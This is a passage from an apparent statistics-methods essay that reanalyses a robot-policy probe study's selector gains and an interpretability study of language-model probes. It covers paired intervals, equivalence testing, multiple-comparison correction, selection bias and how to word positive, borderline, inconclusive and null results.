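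$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Zhang and colleagues give the p-values from this test but not $b$ and $c$. The totals fix $b - c$, and the exact p-value then fixes $b + c$, so both counts can be recovered. For the three-task run, $b - c$ is 25 and $p$ is 0.0614, so $b$ is 95 (pairs in the selector's favour) and $c$ is 70 (pairs against). The same method gives 71 and 39 for the plate, and 66 and 42 for the wine rack. No p-value is available for the drawer.

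| Data | Gain over random choice | 95% interval, unpaired | 95% interval, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-task run | 5.6 | −0.8 to 11.9 | 0.0 to 11.1 |
| Push plate | 10.7 | 2.9 to 18.4 | 3.9 to 17.4 |
| Wine rack | 8.0 | 0.2 to 15.8 | 1.3 to 14.7 |
| Middle drawer | 2.0 | −9.0 to 13.0 | – |

Pairing narrows the intervals by about an eighth, which moves the lower end of the three-task run's interval almost exactly to zero. A result this close to the threshold can fairly be called borderline, whichever side a method puts it on. The rest of this section uses the unpaired intervals so that the drawer task can be compared with the other tasks.

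An interval above zero makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't identify the cause. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes this point about interventions on language models, where an interval can exclude zero because of another structure that correlates with the one being studied. On the plate, the selector's gain could come partly from its access to simulated success, because every arm with that access also had the probe.

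### Significant on the plate, not on the drawer

Zhang and colleagues treat the drawer task as a boundary case. The probe, the policy and the number of candidates are the same as on the plate task, but the gain disappears, so they attribute the difference to the structure of the task. That conclusion requires the gains on the two tasks to differ, which they didn't test.

The difference between the gains is 10.7 − 2.0 = 8.7 points. Its standard error combines those of the two gains:

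$$\sqrt{3.96^2 + 5.61^2} \approx 6.9$$

So $z$ is about 1.3 and $p$ is about 0.21. The interval for the difference runs from −4.8 to 22.1, so the selector may even help slightly more on the drawer than on the plate. A joint test of all three tasks gives $p \approx 0.45$, and the results are compatible with the same gain of about 8 points on each.

Gelman and Stern warned against this kind of comparison in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). They pointed out that even a large difference between two p-values can reflect a small and unreliable difference between the effects, so the problem is not just that 0.05 is an arbitrary threshold. In a later post, *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman gives the example of two identical experiments with $p = 0.2$ and $p = 0.005$. Their results differ by only 1.1 standard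 errors, which could easily happen by chance.

Saying that the larger run failed to replicate the earlier drawer pilot would be too strong. The selector gained 16 points in the pilot, which had 50 attempts per method, but the interval for that gain runs from about −3 to 35 points, and the gains in the two runs differ by only 1.3 standard errors.

Other exploratory runs on the same drawer also leave the question open. The selector gained 32 points with OpenVLA in 50 attempts. When Zhang and colleagues changed how randomly the policy sampled its actions, the selector gained 65 points at one setting and lost 10 at another, with 20 attempts at each. These runs can't be pooled with the main one because they differ from it in more than sample size, but they further weaken any general claim that selection doesn't help on this drawer.

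### How small is no gain?

No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains how to show that it is too small to matter. The researcher first chooses the smallest effect of interest, then tests whether the data rule out effects at least that large in either direction. With a 5% threshold for the test in each direction, this is the same as checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the negative and positive values of that smallest effect.

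The smallest effect of interest should come from the purpose of the study. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. Patients with back pain say they feel slightly better when their rating falls by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, so a treatment that achieves less may not be worth having. For the robot, the smallest effect of interest can be based on computing time. On the drawer, the selector takes 222 seconds longer per attempt than random choice. If it raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, it produces one extra success every 20 attempts, which takes 74 more minutes of computing. Someone unwilling to spend more time than that on each extra success could set the limits at −5 and +5 points.

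The drawer result fails this test. Its 90% interval runs from −7.2 to 11.2 points, beyond both limits. The one-sided p-values are 0.30 for ruling out a gain of 5 points or more and 0.11 for ruling out a loss of 5 points or more.

Lakens describes four outcomes when a researcher runs both an ordinary test and an equivalence test. The tests may show that the effect is different from zero, that it is too small to matter, both, or neither. "Both" can happen in a very large study that reliably detects a trivial effect. The drawer's result is "neither", which Lakens calls undetermined. The plate's gain is different from zero, but its 95% interval starts at 2.9, so the data don't show that it exceeds 5 points.

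Part of the problem is power, the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. An ordinary test at the 5% level has 80% power when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors, which is 16 points with 150 attempts per method. If the true gain on the drawer were 10.7 points, the same as the estimate for the plate, a study of this size would miss it about half the time.

Detecting a 5-point gain with 80% power would take about 1,480 attempts per method, or 11 days of computing at the measured speeds. An equivalence test with 5-point limits would need about 1,600. That may be too much computing for one drawer. If so, the result to report is that we don't know whether the selector helps there.

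When there is no other basis for choosing a limit, Lakens recommends using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. For an equivalence test with 150 attempts per method, that would be about 16 points, and the drawer result would pass. But by the same standard, the plate's 10.7-point gain would be too small to matter. A limit chosen this way reflects how many attempts the study could run, and the report should explain that.

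A replication reanalysed by Lakens is a clearer example of an informative null. The original study had found that people exposed to organic food made harsher moral judgements. In the replication, the two groups differed by 0.03 on a seven-point scale. The reanalysis ruled out an effect as large as 0.384 points, a limit chosen because the original study would have had only a 33% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Reporting that any effect is smaller than 0.384 points is more useful than reporting that the difference was not significant.

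### Correcting for three tasks

If a selector has no effect on any of three tasks and a researcher tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^3$, or about 14%. Holm's correction reduces this chance to at most 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by three and the next by two, and leaves the largest unchanged. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one before it, the researcher raises it to match.

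| Task | p-value | Holm-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Push plate | 0.0029 | 0.009 |
| Wine rack | 0.0264 | 0.053 |
| Middle drawer | about 0.7 (unpaired) | about 0.7 |

The plate result easily survives the correction, but the rack result becomes borderline. The evidence about the rack hasn't changed. The correction is needed because the researcher would have reported a positive result on any of the three tasks.

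Someone who had decided in advance to test only the rack could use the uncorrected p-value of 0.026, but a claim that selection helps on at least one of these tasks needs the correction. Zhang and colleagues call the rack result the second independent confirmation that the probe is doing something systematic. The rack and plate attempts are separate, but with an adjusted p-value of 0.053, the rack result is weak confirmation.

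### Fresh data after a promising result

After the three-task run, Zhang and colleagues ran more attempts on the plate and the rack but not on the drawer, and they don't explain why. If they picked those two tasks because the selector had done well on them, the merged totals are biased upwards, because they include the results that led to the choice.

If the selector has no effect on any task, choosing the best two of three tasks still produces an expected average gain of about 2.4 points. This is because each measured gain has a standard error of about 5.6 points with 150 attempts per method, and the best two of three gains average 0.42 standard errors above zero. Pooling the original attempts with an equal number of new ones halves this bias to 1.2 points. The expected gain in the new attempts alone is zero, because they played no part in the choice of tasks.

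In this case, the bias from picking two tasks out of three would be small, but it grows with the number of options. If 20 tasks produced no real gain, the best of them would still show a gain of about 10 points on average.

The follow-up attempts at the plate and the rack avoid this bias. The selector succeeded in 133 of 300 attempts, against 99 for random choice, a gain of 11.3 points (interval 3.6 to 19.1, $p \approx 0.004$). The gain on the same two tasks in the first run was 7.3 points. If that gain had been due to luck, it would tend to shrink in fresh data, and it didn't. This is the best evidence in the study that the selector beats random choice.

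These counts again assume that the merged totals include the first run, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues listing separate random seeds for that run and each follow-up. The counts combine the two tasks, so they can't show whether the gain held up on each. Publishing the follow-up results separately would settle this.

The merged rows also overlap with the three-task row. Of the 450 attempts per method in the three-task run, 300 appear again in the rows for the plate and the rack. The first of the three p-values (0.061, 0.003 and 0.026) is therefore based partly on the same attempts as the other two, so the three are not separate pieces of evidence.

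### How many independent observations?

All these intervals assume that attempts are independent. The matched pairs break this assumption most clearly, since many of them share recorded attempts. If observations come in clusters of $m$ and those in the same cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of an average rises by a factor of about

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If the pairs were independent, the main probe's accuracy of 94.2% would have an interval of plus or minus 0.7 points. If they instead formed clusters of 30 with a correlation of 0.3 within each cluster, the variance would be 9.7 times as large. The 4,605 pairs would then carry about as much information as 475 independent ones, and the interval would widen to plus or minus 2.1 points. The actual cluster sizes and correlation are unknown, so the interval should come from resampling whole attempts.

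Even that interval would apply only to new attempts at the same three tasks. Generalizing to other tasks requires treating each task as one observation, and three observations are too few for a useful interval. They are also too few for a useful interval on $R^2$ for new tasks.

The online runs may have a milder version of the problem. Zhang and colleagues spread the attempts over three servers. If each server used the same set of starting positions, attempts from the same position would tend to have similar results, so the interval should come from resampling positions.

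### Choosing the best layer on the test data

Choosing each network's best layer by its score on the test data, as Zhang and colleagues did, inflates the decoding scores. Suppose a network has ten equally good layers and each measured $R^2$ has an independent error of 0.02. The highest of the ten scores will exceed the true value by 0.03 on average. The best robot policies led DINOv2 by 0.04 on new tasks, so a bias of this size could account for most of their lead. DINOv2's score isn't inflated this way because it has only one set of features. In practice, the bias is smaller because the layers share a test set, which makes their errors correlated.

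The usual solution is to train the probes on one part of the data, choose the layer on a second and report the score from a third. Another is to fix the layer in advance, for example at a set fraction of the network's depth. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting scores across layers, not just the peak, and repeating the analysis with different seeds and data splits. A peak in one layer with low scores on either side is more likely to be due to luck than a smooth rise over several layers is.

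### The completed record

The table below has a row for each stage of the robot study, except that the online stage is split into separate rows where the verdicts differ. A result is confirmatory if the researcher fixed the claim, comparison and analysis before collecting the data, and exploratory otherwise. Zhang and colleagues don't mention a written plan, but they fixed the number of candidates before the three-task run and distinguish that run from their pilots, so that run comes closest to being confirmatory.

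| Stage and claim | Comparator | Effect | 95% interval | Status | Verdict | What the verdict does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decodability: Pi0.5's hidden states predict discounted success on new attempts | Random projection | $R^2$ higher by 0.18 | Not reported | Exploratory | Positive | That the signal is specific to robot policies (DINOv2 is only 0.05 behind) |
| Matched control: the probe ranks frames from the same task and timestep | Chance, 50% | 42 points above chance, average of ten probes | Not reported; the probes range from 40 to 44 | Exploratory | Positive for these two shortcuts | That the probe detects more than visible progress, or works on the other seven tasks |
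| Online utility: the selector improves success across three tasks | Random choice | 5.6 points | −0.8 to 11.9 | Closest to confirmatory | Borderline | That the probe caused any gain |
| Online utility: it does so on the plate and rack in fresh attempts | Random choice | 11.3 points | 3.6 to 19.1 | Fresh data, analysed afterwards | Positive | That the probe caused the gain, or that both tasks improved |
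| Online utility: it does so on the drawer | Random choice | 2.0 points | −9.0 to 13.0 | Part of the three-task run | Inconclusive | That selection doesn't help there |
| Use by the model: Pi0.5's own computation depends on the signal | An equally large edit in a random direction | – | – | – | Not tested | Anything about use |

The row for use by the model is worth including even though it is empty, because without it a reader could easily take the positive results above as evidence that Pi0.5 uses the signal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims in a similar way and lists the evidence each one still needs.

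The comparator column serves a similar purpose. It keeps readers from crediting the selector with the plate's whole rise over greedy decoding.

### Results that are neither positive nor null

Some experiments fail in ways that fit none of these verdicts. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) report several in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They studied language models that write out their reasoning, and asked whether a probe that seems to detect the model's final answer is really detecting the answer option the model is about to mention.

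The main test examined the hidden state just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong option. Probing that state identified the option the model was about to name with 96.6% accuracy, but identified the final answer with only 22.1% accuracy, compared with 18.6% for guessing. In another test, which used Qwen3-8B, a different task and a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the option the model was about to name.

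Han and colleagues sort their results into five tiers:

- Primary results passed every criterion that the researchers had fixed in advance.
- The Qwen3-8B result has its own tier. They fixed its rules before generating the data, but only after two attempts at the same test on other models had failed.
- Limited results include one from a set of 61 items, when the plan required 150, and a null result that covers a single layer and position.
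- Exploratory results come from an analysis whose rules they wrote after an earlier check had failed.
- Results in the last tier support nothing, because a control failed or a probe didn't train.

Readers can't inspect the plan because it was an internal document, so they have to trust the labels. But the tiers still keep them from counting a failed experiment as evidence for or against the claim.

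The individual verdicts are just as useful. The result on the set of 61 items is "underpowered", even though its estimate pointed the same way as the main result. In another experiment, probes trained on shuffled labels reached 42.6% accuracy where chance is 33.3%, so the verdict is "held" until someone explains why. A steering experiment is "uninterpretable" because an edit that should have changed the model's answer did so in none of 400 cases. Walsh and Barkett's steering of bets could have been given the same verdict, because the positive control had almost no effect.

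In one experiment, the probes for the next option mostly failed to learn even their training data, and Han and colleagues therefore report no accuracy for them. A probe that has failed to learn performs at chance whatever the hidden states contain, so reporting its accuracy as a null result would be misleading.

They also measured how sensitive a probe was before interpreting its low score. They added a vector for the right answer to the hidden states at known strengths and retrained the probe. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 31.7% when the added signal was at a tenth of its full strength, and to 24.9% at about a thirtieth. A natural signal of the same form at a tenth of that full strength would therefore probably have shown up, but the probe could have missed a weaker one or one that the model encodes differently. This test gives a null decoding result the equivalent of a smallest detectable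 effect.

Even with this care, a threshold can make similar results look different. Han and colleagues count the final answer as undetected in the main test, where accuracy was 3.5 points above guessing, but as readable in a larger set that included later positions, where it was 4.5 points above. Most of the difference in verdicts comes from the size of the sets, which had 353 and 883 items respectively. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the signal was absent from the first set or the set was too small for them to detect it.

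### Wording for four kinds of result

The sentences below show how much a short report can include. The first three use the robot results.

For a positive result:

> In 300 new attempts per method on the plate and rack tasks, the selector succeeded 11.3 percentage points more often than random choice (95% interval 3.6 to 19.1). The selector also had access to simulated success, so we can't say how much of the gain came from the probe.

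For a borderline result:

> Across three tasks, the selector succeeded 5.6 percentage points more often than random choice (95% interval −0.8 to 11.9; exact paired p = 0.061). The data suggest a gain but are also compatible with no gain.

"Approached significance" would be a poor description of a borderline result, since it implies that more data would have made the result significant. With more data, a borderline result is about as likely to move away from the threshold as towards it.

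For an inconclusive result:

> On the drawer, the selector's success rate was 2.0 percentage points higher than that of random choice (95% interval −9.0 to 13.0). With 150 attempts per method, we can't distinguish a useful gain from no gain or a loss.

For an informative null, the robot study has no example, so this one uses invented numbers:

> In 1,600 attempts per method on the drawer, the selector succeeded 0.3 percentage points more often than random choice (90% interval −2.5 to 3.1). We had decided beforehand that a difference under 5 points would not justify the extra computation, and the interval excludes a larger one. Choosing with knowledge of the outcomes gained 12 points on the same candidates, so better choices were available.

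The last sentence of the invented example matters as much as the interval because it rules out a lack of better candidates as the explanation.
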